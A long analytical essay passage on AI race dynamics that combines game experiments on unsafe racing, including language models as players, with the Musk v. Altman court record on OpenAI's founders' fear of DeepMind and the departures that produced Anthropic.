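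To find out what influenced players' choices from one round to the next, the researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. They adjusted for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, and allowed for how two players in the same game influence each other.

The competitor's last move mattered most. If the competitor had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next were about 2.3 times as high. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 70%. In a more detailed model that lets the factors affect one another, the same 50% chance would rise to 65% for a player who had just chosen Safe.

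The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The simpler model shows no clear effect of position. In the detailed model, after a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raises the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would move a player from a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the model leaves out what the player did in round 1. But after choosing Unsafe themselves, players who are ahead are estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again.

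Being ahead might calm people down, but this would be hard to see because unsafe play is faster, so habitual risk-takers tend to end up in front and make leaders look reckless. Including the first-round choice in the analysis partly corrects for this. But in the analysis the researchers planned in advance, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, both effects fall just short of significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore be pairs settling into shared habits. Fernández Domingos and Han describe both findings as exploratory associations, not proof of cause. A researcher could test the cause directly by scripting the competitor's moves.

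Players' attitude to risk made no detectable difference to how unsafely they played. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalyzed the same data and found almost no correlation (−0.015) between that choice and unsafe play. This is slight evidence against the idea that races turn unsafe because reckless people are in charge, though a gamble worth at most £1.40 is a weak measure of recklessness.

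### Four simple strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han then asked whether four simple strategies could explain the behavior they observed. Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe come from the older SAFE/UNSAFE game. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe and then copies the competitor. The fourth strategy, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, also copies the competitor but opens with Unsafe.

In a simulated population whose members tend to imitate whoever earns more, Always Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10%. At 60%, the best strategy is to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to open with Safe and then copy the rival. Opening with Safe does best at 90% because, against an unsafe competitor, a player who does so and then copies stays half a step behind for the whole race, so the competitor wins and only the competitor risks a setback. Staying behind would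 not protect the player if the disaster would hit everyone.

When imitation is strong, the model predicts that players choose Unsafe about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels, whereas people chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The researchers got a better match by making imitation very weak and adding random switching between strategies. But an even mix of the four strategies would play Unsafe half the time at any level of risk, so this match is little evidence that people were using them. Pham and colleagues sorted the players by how they played, and put 39% in a group that started cautiously and 50% in a group that started aggressively and then responded to the competitor's moves. They describe the sorting as noisy.

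### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues also gave the game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

People and models played in different ways that the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices in nearly every decision at low risk and in almost none at high risk, so it responded to risk much more sharply than people did. The competitor's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it predicted almost nothing about what GPT-5-nano did. Individual people differed from one another far more than repeated runs of most of the models did.

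These results are a poor guide to how people would behave. Telling a model in its instructions that it was a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model can also give sensible-looking answers without understanding how the game works. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

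In races among three to five copies of a model, adding players had no consistent effect on how often the model made unsafe decisions. GPT-5-nano's decisions were unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. With no personality assigned, it made unsafe decisions more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When its instructions described a risk-loving executive, it made them more often when it was leading.

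### Penalties, monitoring and agreements

The July 2026 experiment came out of a Teesside University project, *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, which aimed to test sanctions, rewards and safety agreements on human players. The July paper does not test any of these measures, and most of the evidence on them comes from simulated players.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) let developers in the SAFE/UNSAFE game punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down. This generally reduced unsafe behavior, even when the punishment was not very efficient. Like a lawsuit against a feared competitor, the punishment slows one rival, but here the target can escape it by playing SAFE.

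Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play a user, a developer and a regulator. Developing safely lowered the developer's payoff by 0.5, and a regulator that enforced the rules fined an unsafe developer 1.5, so safe development gave the higher payoff only if the regulator enforced them. When users could see the regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust the product, agents built on GPT-4o moved toward trust and safe development, while agents built on Mistral Large moved toward low trust. Each game had only one developer, so the experiment tested the effect of a fine without pressure from a rival.

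Intelligence Rising is a much looser game, a role-playing exercise in which teams, usually of two or three people, act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions. In at least ten of them, most of the players worked in AI development or governance. Company teams often recruited researchers from competitors, and stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves until near the end of the game.

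In a few sessions, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. This is weak evidence that companies and states might break such agreements, because the facilitators had designed the game and judged its outcomes, had written records of only 17 sessions, and had no comparison group without the pressure to race.

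### From the game to the labs

It is hard to guess whether racing for billions of dollars instead of a £2 prize would make people more careful about a setback or more determined to win. Labs also make decisions through executives, boards and safety staff, any of whom might block or demand a hasty response to a rival. The teams in Intelligence Rising raced too, but nobody ran the same game with individuals, so it does not isolate the effect of deciding as a group.

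Players in the July 2026 experiment saw every unsafe choice as soon as the round ended. A lab rarely sees how much testing a rival has skipped, so it relies on rumor, published reports and its opinion of the people in charge. This uncertainty could weaken the copying that the experiment found, or lead a lab to respond to unsafe choices that its rival never made. The setback also fell only on the player who caused it, as in the older game.

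Players who knew nothing about each other chose Unsafe more than half the time. The experiment thus shows that people will race unsafely even without a personal grievance, as Fudenberg and Koh's model of purely profit-seeking firms had implied.

The experiment is less informative about distrust of a rival who has not yet done anything, which is the kind lab leaders have often described. Only a player's first move cannot be a reaction, and people who opened with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later. But they may have opened that way because they distrusted the competitor or because they wanted the prize. The researchers surveyed players after the game about what they had expected and why, but left the free-text answers out of the public data.

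The preemptive strike game, used by psychologists, separates these motives better. As *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* describes it, two people each start with a sum such as 1,500 yen and have about a minute in which either may press a button. Pressing costs the attacker 100 yen and the other player 1,000, and it stops the other player from striking back. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Someone who cares only about money therefore has a reason to press only if they expect the other player to do so.

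*War or Peace?* used this game to study Americans' attitudes to China. Americans were less likely to strike first at a Chinese player after reading favorable media accounts of economic ties between the two countries, and more likely to after reading unfavorable ones. When asked about a version in which the other player could not attack, they reported little wish to strike, which suggests that fear was a stronger motive than spite. The accounts changed behavior before the other player had done anything, but unlike the leaders of AI labs, the participants knew almost nothing else about the person they faced.

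## The court record on OpenAI's founders and DeepMind

Unlike the volunteers in the race experiments, who knew nothing about their opponents, OpenAI's founders knew something about their rivals. Musk had dined with Hassabis, Sutskever had worked for Google, and from 2015 to 2019 the founders wrote to each other about Hassabis and Google. Much of that correspondence came out in Musk v. Altman, in which Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of abandoning the lab's charitable mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, and the court ruled against Musk, according to KQED's *Musk v. Altman was peak Silicon Valley theatrics*.

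The exhibits are mostly emails and text messages, along with pages from Brockman's private journal. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* goes through them one at a time, and *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* transcribes many of the emails in full. Lawyers chose the exhibits to win a dispute about a charity, in which Musk's side wanted to show that the founders had betrayed his trust, and OpenAI's side wanted to show that he had wanted the company for himself. Google was not a party, so neither side had much reason to present Hassabis fairly.

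In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking lines from Brockman's journal and printed longer extracts of its own choosing. These show that Brockman often wrote down what other people were saying, so a line in the journal is not always his own opinion. The published documents may also be incomplete. In October 2025, when a judge unsealed some 2018 texts between Musk and his adviser Shivon Zilis, OpenAI was still pressing both of them for more documents, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025).

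### Fear of Hassabis and of Google

On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He did not name any individual. His reasoning assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever anyone else does, which is the assumption that makes a dangerous race look rational in Tan's model.

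Musk's fear was more personal. Brockman testified that Musk talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years. At a dinner with Musk and Altman, the first thing he recalled Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of a Verge article. As a defendant, Brockman had reason to make Musk sound obsessed, but Musk's own emails support his account. In November 2015 Musk proposed calling the new lab "Freemind" because the name suggested the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach."

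In the best-known of these emails, from February 22, 2016, Musk answered a question from Brockman about how much to pay new researchers. He told Brockman and Altman to spend more, writing that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." Three days earlier, he had guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. As the lab's main donor, Musk would bear much of the cost of higher pay, which makes it likelier that he meant what he wrote, though he may have been exaggerating to motivate his staff.

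Musk traced OpenAI's origin to a quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He testified that Page was unconcerned by the idea of AI wiping out humanity. According to a New York Times account that a reader quotes in a comment on *OpenAI email archives*, Page called Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. Another reader quotes an interview in which Musk complained that Page was not taking AI safety seriously enough. Better safety work at Google might have answered that complaint, but it would not have addressed the "one mind" Musk expected DeepMind to build, because he feared one person controlling even a perfectly safe AI. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates the quarrel to 2013. If that is right, two years passed between the quarrel and Musk starting a lab.

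### Hassabis's objection to open AI

Hassabis had his own doubts about OpenAI. On January 2, 2016, three weeks after its launch, he emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket and then turned to the interviews in which OpenAI's founders were praising open-source AI, meaning AI that anyone may copy and modify. He presumed Musk realized that openness was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem." There were good arguments, he went on, that the approach was "actually very dangerous," and he linked to an essay called *Should AI Be Open?* and asked for Musk's counterarguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) prints the exchange. (Digitpatrox has him writing "the AI problem," but both full transcriptions have "safety.")

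Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever summarized the essay for them. According to his summary, if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. Sutskever did not dispute this, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone would share the benefits, not necessarily the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes." Musk replied "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis had written.

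The exhibit contains no reply to Hassabis. His argument suited his employer, which had more to lose than a new nonprofit if openness became the fashion. Later in 2016, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to talk because they feared OpenAI would make all closed AI look wrong. Even so, Hassabis, whom Musk suspected of wanting to rule the world, had raised a safety problem that OpenAI's chief scientist thought was real, and had invited a discussion of it. The founders doubted his motives, but an exchange of arguments might have narrowed the disagreement over their judgment, which he doubted. They settled their side of that disagreement without him.

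### Building a counterweight

Google's size influenced the plans for OpenAI before the lab had a name. In November 2015 the plan was to announce $100 million in funding. Musk wanted "a much bigger number" so that the lab would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. On launch day he told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side.

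Not all the founders talked this way. Brockman hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely," and to make the conversation about humanity winning rather than any one company. That neutrality was hard to reconcile with the mission Altman had proposed in June, to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, because being first meant competing with other labs.

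By December 2016 Musk was having second thoughts about the nonprofit. He told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move" because its sense of urgency was lower. There were other pressures to change the structure. In July 2017 Sutskever argued that OpenAI would need large amounts of capital for computing hardware. He estimated that Google Brain, then a separate AI lab inside Google, had around 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 at Facebook's lab. The same month Musk read that Beijing wanted to lead in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project.

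One reader of *OpenAI email archives* doubts that Musk's complaint about Page mattered much in his decision to fund OpenAI. People like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it best, the reader argues, so Musk would have found fault with whoever was ahead. If so, founders would probably spend little effort on joining and improving somebody else's project. The emails fit this reasonably well, since Altman went from "someone other than Google" to a plan for a new lab within a single email. Money mattered too. Brockman admitted in his deposition that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motive, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). But Musk had no prospect of profit from the original nonprofit, and he later wrote that he had provided most of its early money. Fear of DeepMind is probably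 a large part of why he did so.

### "AGI dictatorship"

In the summer of 2017, the founders negotiated over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, and the question of who could be trusted with AGI now applied to them. Altman had suggested splitting the equity equally among himself, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, but Musk refused. According to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, Brockman testified that Musk told them, "You guys are great but I could start another AI company tomorrow." A later proposal gave Musk 51.2% and the other three founders about 11% each. Musk withheld his usual $5 million quarterly donation during the negotiations.

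Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. On September 20, 2017, they emailed Musk and Altman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts," to explain why they had held back. They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." He had told them he did not want such control, but the negotiations had convinced them that it was extremely important to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. They wrote, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, especially when they could design one that prevented this.

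They also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, because his stated reasons kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the thought of money in two or three years had kept them from pushing harder on control.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying at the nonprofit. In his defense, he had described his control as temporary a week earlier, though he did not repeat the point that day. He had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, of whom he would appoint four, and said that if everyone else on it opposed him, "we should probably lose." Brockman and Sutskever would have had to trust that this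 plan would last until AGI was close, when giving up control would be hardest. OpenAI also says Musk surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI when they discussed who might succeed him. This is OpenAI's recollection as a party to litigation with Musk, and the post containing it also calls his lawsuits harassment.

This email is better evidence of sincere distrust than most of the exhibits, because the founders who sent it risked losing their main donor. Its mention of Hassabis is weaker evidence, because they were trying to persuade Musk, who already feared Hassabis, and agreeing with that fear made their point easier to accept. They objected to the control Musk would hold, and would have objected to anyone else holding it. If that was also the problem with Hassabis, a new lab could not solve it, since somebody would have to run that lab too. They proposed a structure that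 gave nobody absolute control.

It did not reconcile the founders. Zilis reported to Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and needed ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. By November, Brockman was writing in his journal about Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out," and worrying about what would happen if Musk, who had been their partner, started a competitor. OpenAI's founders now feared a second rival in addition to DeepMind.

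A much-quoted note from the same files suggests a less anxious attitude. It mentions "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever, gotta get there first" and adds that "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad." PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* attributes the undated note to Altman and guesses that it was written between 2016 and 2018. The attribution is doubtful, because the clipped jottings and shifts of speaker look much more like Brockman's journal. Lopatto reports that Brockman described the journal in court as disorganized thoughts that sometimes contradicted each other. If the note is his, he may have been writing down someone else's words, possibly Altman's. "Brain" is more likely to mean Google Brain than the neural chips PC Gamer suggests. The note mentions Musk having "given it to us," so it probably dates from after he withdrew. It can safely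 show only that someone close to OpenAI's leadership found the prospect of winning attractive as well as necessary.

### The turn to Tesla

Musk gave up on OpenAI over the winter. On January 31, 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, which Karpathy called an imperfect measure. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Forty-two minutes later Musk wrote to OpenAI's founders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that without dramatic action everyone but Google would become irrelevant.

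That night Karpathy sent Musk a longer argument. He wrote that DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power, and might since have doubled, and that OpenAI could not raise money on that scale. OpenAI might even be making things worse by publishing its research, because Google could copy any advance and apply it with far more hardware. He thought the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla and use Tesla as its "cash cow." OpenAI's researchers would help finish Tesla's self-driving system, and car sales would then pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, agreeing that only Tesla could "even hope to hold a candle to Google," though he thought its chances were small.

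Both men worked for Tesla, which would have gained a research team whether or not it caught up with Google. OpenAI's founders had already resisted the idea, and Musk left the board in February. In November 2018 he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the game company Valve, that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could be an effective counterweight and was trying to build one through Tesla instead, to "keep Google honest." On December 26 he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%." He added, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis."

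Both outbursts followed signs of DeepMind's progress. The January email came after a count of papers, and the December email linked to a newspaper article about AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Neither the count nor the article contained news about Hassabis's character. Musk had formed his opinion of Hassabis years before, and DeepMind's progress made him act on it. His opinion probably mattered too, since he showed no comparable alarm about the universities on Karpathy's chart, though that may also be because none of them could have challenged Google.

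Altman took the demand for resources seriously. In January 2018 the founders had considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Altman reported "a lot of concerns" among OpenAI's safety staff about its possible effects, and the founders dropped it. In March 2019 they set up a for-profit arm that could take billions from investors. When Musk complained the next year about OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, Altman replied that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars." By then, fear of one competitor had helped produce an AI program at Tesla and a far better-funded OpenAI. The emails contain much less evidence about whether anyone tested less or took greater technical risks because of that fear.

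### Hiring from Google, then from OpenAI

In a deposition in September 2025, Musk called Sutskever OpenAI's "most crucial recruit." He said Sutskever went back and forth between OpenAI and Google while Page, Google's other co-founder Sergey Brin, and Hassabis "did everything they could" to keep him. Brockman credited Musk with helping to persuade Sutskever to join. Sutskever came from Google Brain, not, as some accounts imply, from DeepMind, the lab OpenAI's founders most feared.

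The rivalry soon affected salaries. On the morning of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" the next day to kill the new lab, and that its people were cornering recruits at a conference. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore counteroffers. Altman's warning was hearsay, and judging by the few figures in the emails, DeepMind was probably not the highest bidder. Brockman noted that it had offered one recruit a total of $250,000 a year. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, a Google Brain researcher whom OpenAI wanted, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock, and Facebook had verbally offered another recruit about $1.25 million. OpenAI paid Sutskever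 more than $1.9 million in 2016, and he said he had turned down offers several times as large, according to The Verge (2024).

In these emails the founders discuss what each researcher would add to OpenAI and hardly mention what Google would lose. But Musk said in his deposition that Sutskever's decision to join OpenAI "ended the friendship with Larry Page," who had not spoken to him since. Their argument about whether AI might replace humanity had already strained the friendship. When it ended, Musk lost whatever private influence he might have had over Google, the company he feared.

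Musk later recruited from OpenAI. OpenAI says that early in 2017 he asked its researchers to help fix Tesla's driver-assistance software, and that Karpathy was among those who did. In June Musk hired Karpathy to run Tesla Vision. Musk wrote that he expected the people at OpenAI to want to kill him for it, "but it had to be done." He was still on OpenAI's board and had not yet given up on the organization, so his most likely motive was simply that Tesla needed someone to run its computer vision work.

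That October, Musk told his Neuralink co-founder Ben Rapoport to hire "independently or directly from OpenAI," which is harder to reconcile with concern about DeepMind. Earlier that month, according to OpenAI, Zilis had told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to sign a non-solicitation agreement, a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. Their September email also mentions such an agreement. If Musk thought OpenAI was the world's main protection against Hassabis, he had good reason to keep its scientists there, but not to let a brain-implant company recruit them.

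As Musk was leaving OpenAI's board in February 2018, he texted Zilis that Tesla would "actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI" and that more would come later without active recruiting. She thought there was "some probability" he could get Sutskever. Musk expected OpenAI to have little chance of becoming a serious force if he concentrated on Tesla, and hiring away its staff could help make that true. If he believed that only Tesla could compete with Google, it made sense for him to move the best people there. The record does not show how many moved. In March, Zilis reported that Karpathy had three candidates for Tesla's AI team, but she did not name their employers. OpenAI's lawyers used such messages at the trial to attack Musk's credibility, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

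### The plea to slow Hassabis down

The hiring plan comes from the same exchange of texts as the most direct proposal in the record for slowing one rival. Zilis, a venture capitalist, had advised OpenAI since 2016. She testified that from 2017 she worked on Musk's "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI," as Lopatto reported. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that she sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, so Digitpatrox is wrong to call her a board member at the time. In March 2018 she advised Musk that it was best for her "not to join for now," and OpenAI's list of directors from a year later does not include her. Her plea was therefore private advice to Musk, not a proposal from an OpenAI director.

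On February 16, 2018, Zilis wrote to Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. She called this "the only non-negotiable net good action I can see." She told Musk he did not realize how much he could influence Hassabis "directly or otherwise slow him down." She said she was not a malicious person, but that it felt "fundamentally irresponsible to not find a way to slow or alter his path." Musk suggested talking by phone that night and added, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way." Zilis asked to make the case anyway and promised to leave him alone about it afterward. She wrote that she had needed to say it once because it had been plaguing her.

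She did not explain her reasons, but a serious argument can be drawn from the emails of the preceding months. Whoever controls the first AGI may gain power that nobody can take back. DeepMind was the most likely to build it, and Musk and OpenAI's founders had all said they feared what Hassabis might do with it. Musk had just said that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google and that Tesla would probably fail too. If no counterweight could be ready in time, delay was the only protection left. Delay would only postpone the benefits of AI, whereas a dictatorship might be permanent. On these premises, even a small chance of slowing Hassabis was worth taking.

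The exhibits contain very little evidence for the premise about Hassabis: Musk's impressions from a dinner, his phrase about "one mind," and some gossip. In July 2018 Zilis passed on a rumor that a few DeepMind staff avoided company email because they suspected Hassabis of reading it, and met without phones in a London coffee shop to talk away from him. She had heard it from Altman, who was competing with Hassabis, and from another friend. Even if the rumor was true, it fell far short of showing that Hassabis was a dictator. The most direct evidence of his views in the exhibits is the January 2016 email, which warned against making dangerous AI too easy to build.

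The claim that nobody could catch up was also wrong. Musk's forecast applied only if OpenAI's resources stayed as they were, and OpenAI later found the billions he said it needed. In August 2026 Axios described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Zilis could not have known this in 2018, but her claim that slowing Hassabis was the only good action left depended on a confident prediction about a young industry.

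It is also unclear whether a delay would have helped. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, slowing the leader can raise the risk of disaster by shrinking its lead. Safety researchers might have used the extra time well, but Zilis was proposing to slow only DeepMind. In the same exchange Musk was planning to build up Tesla's AI team, so a rival would have sped up during the delay.

Her words "alter his path" could also mean that Musk would only have persuaded Hassabis to be more careful or to share control. Persuasion would have been easier to defend, and Hassabis had asked for Musk's arguments two years earlier. But the same reasoning would have justified Brockman and Sutskever in slowing Musk, whom they suspected of wanting the same kind of control he feared in Hassabis.

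Nothing on Field's list of exhibits shows that anyone acted on the plea. The list stops at April 30, 2026, during the trial's first week, and none of its exhibits records what Musk and Zilis said by phone. In a partly redacted copy of the texts, black bars interrupt her promise to leave him alone "on the Demis stuff." The fuller version that PC Gamer prints shows that at least one of the bars hid only her sympathy for how much he had to deal with. In court, OpenAI's lawyer used the exchange to show that Zilis had stayed close to OpenAI and kept Musk informed, according to The Verge's *Musk asked Shivon Zilis to stay 'close and friendly' with OpenAI*. The last exhibit on the list to mention Hassabis is a March 2019 text in which Altman told Musk he had "some mild Demis updates to share," which they also agreed to discuss by phone.

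## Founders' accounts of leaving to build rival labs

The people who later left OpenAI to start rival labs had worked for years with the leaders they came to distrust. They therefore had better grounds for their opinions than OpenAI's founders, who had feared Hassabis on the basis of a dinner and some gossip. But much less of the departing employees' private correspondence is public. Most of the evidence comes from interviews that they or unnamed colleagues gave years later, when the labs were already competing.

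Two long investigations cover the split from OpenAI that produced Anthropic. The Greek newspaper To Vima carries one by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, who spoke to current and former employees of both companies. Kevin Roose published the other in The Atlantic on September 29, 2026, after interviewing more than 150 people and obtaining internal emails and chat logs. Two Chinese articles summarize his findings, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026).

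### Disputes at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016. The next year he wrote a 26-page internal essay arguing that AI models get smarter mainly by getting bigger. He later led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT.

Amodei's first serious dispute with the leadership was about money. In the fall of 2017, as Musk was withdrawing, an adviser Amodei had hired gave a presentation on how OpenAI might coordinate the AI companies and eventually help bring about an international agreement. According to To Vima, Brockman saw this as a way to raise funds, because OpenAI could sell AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilize the world order. These included Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea amounted to treason and considered quitting.

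Roose's sources remember a more developed scheme, the "Countries Plan." According to 龙's summary, five people told Roose that Brockman and Sutskever had proposed auctioning the rights to OpenAI's future AGI to major governments. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take such an important technology from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money to build it. In December 2017, Amodei emailed them and other executives that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

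Amodei's email is the best evidence because he wrote it three years before he had a competing company to promote. It shows that he objected to what he understood as a sale, but not how seriously his colleagues took the idea. Both sides may be partly right, since 量子位 reports that the plan began as a consortium of countries that would develop AGI together and share its benefits, and only later became a contest for priority access.

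Other disputes were about who should run the lab. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each employee had contributed, and between 10% and 20% of OpenAI's 60 staff then lost their jobs. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei felt the promises conflicted, although Brockman and Sutskever could have the power to fire Altman without running the lab themselves.

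Amodei also fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project, and complained that he got too little credit. One quarrel began when he learned that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In 2019 he asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and told the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had promised "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in." A few months later Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. He said another executive had told him this. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it.

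By then Amodei was keeping a record of occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. According to 龙, one concerned the private test of GPT-3. Altman gave him a list of approved customers, and Amodei said he later found a longer one. Another concerned a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. When Microsoft was negotiating to invest $1 billion, Amodei wanted to be sure that Microsoft could not block a future takeover of OpenAI, which he saw as the most likely way of keeping that promise. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree, and Amodei did not accept that explanation. Someone who keeps such a record will naturally collect incidents that support his suspicion. But the Microsoft dispute had an obvious bearing on safety, much more than the fights over Brockman's role and the Obama meeting, because it was about whether OpenAI would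 give up a race it might win.

### The departure

Toward the end of 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Sutskever described similar demands in October 2025, testifying under oath in Musk v. Altman. He recalled that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever admitted that he did not know the exact conditions, but his sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. Sutskever had no reason to flatter Altman, whom he had tried to remove in 2023, but Amodei's demands had threatened Sutskever's own job running research.

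Amodei's demand to report to the board could have come from distrust of his superiors or from a desire for more power. It does suggest that he might have accepted working at the same lab, with Altman still in charge of much of it, if he had enough independence.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting two kinds of AI company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo describes the split less personally than his later interviews do, as a disagreement over what an AI company is for.

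According to 量子位, the departing employees were meanwhile using a secret Slack group to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money and how many GPUs they would need. They called their negotiations with OpenAI "The Divorce." The two sides discussed how many OpenAI employees could go, how long each side should refrain from hiring the other's staff, and whether they could criticize each other in public. Seven of the departing employees announced they were leaving at a staff video meeting in December 2020, and OpenAI immediately cut off their access to the meeting, their email and their laptops. Several more employees followed within weeks.

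### What Amodei and Altman have said since

Amodei's explanation has become more personal over time. At a conference in 2023, he said that the founders had shared two beliefs, that larger models would keep improving almost without limit and that these models also needed strong safeguards. He added, "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands*). Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the founding without mentioning OpenAI. It says that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and that the founders were not confident it would go well.

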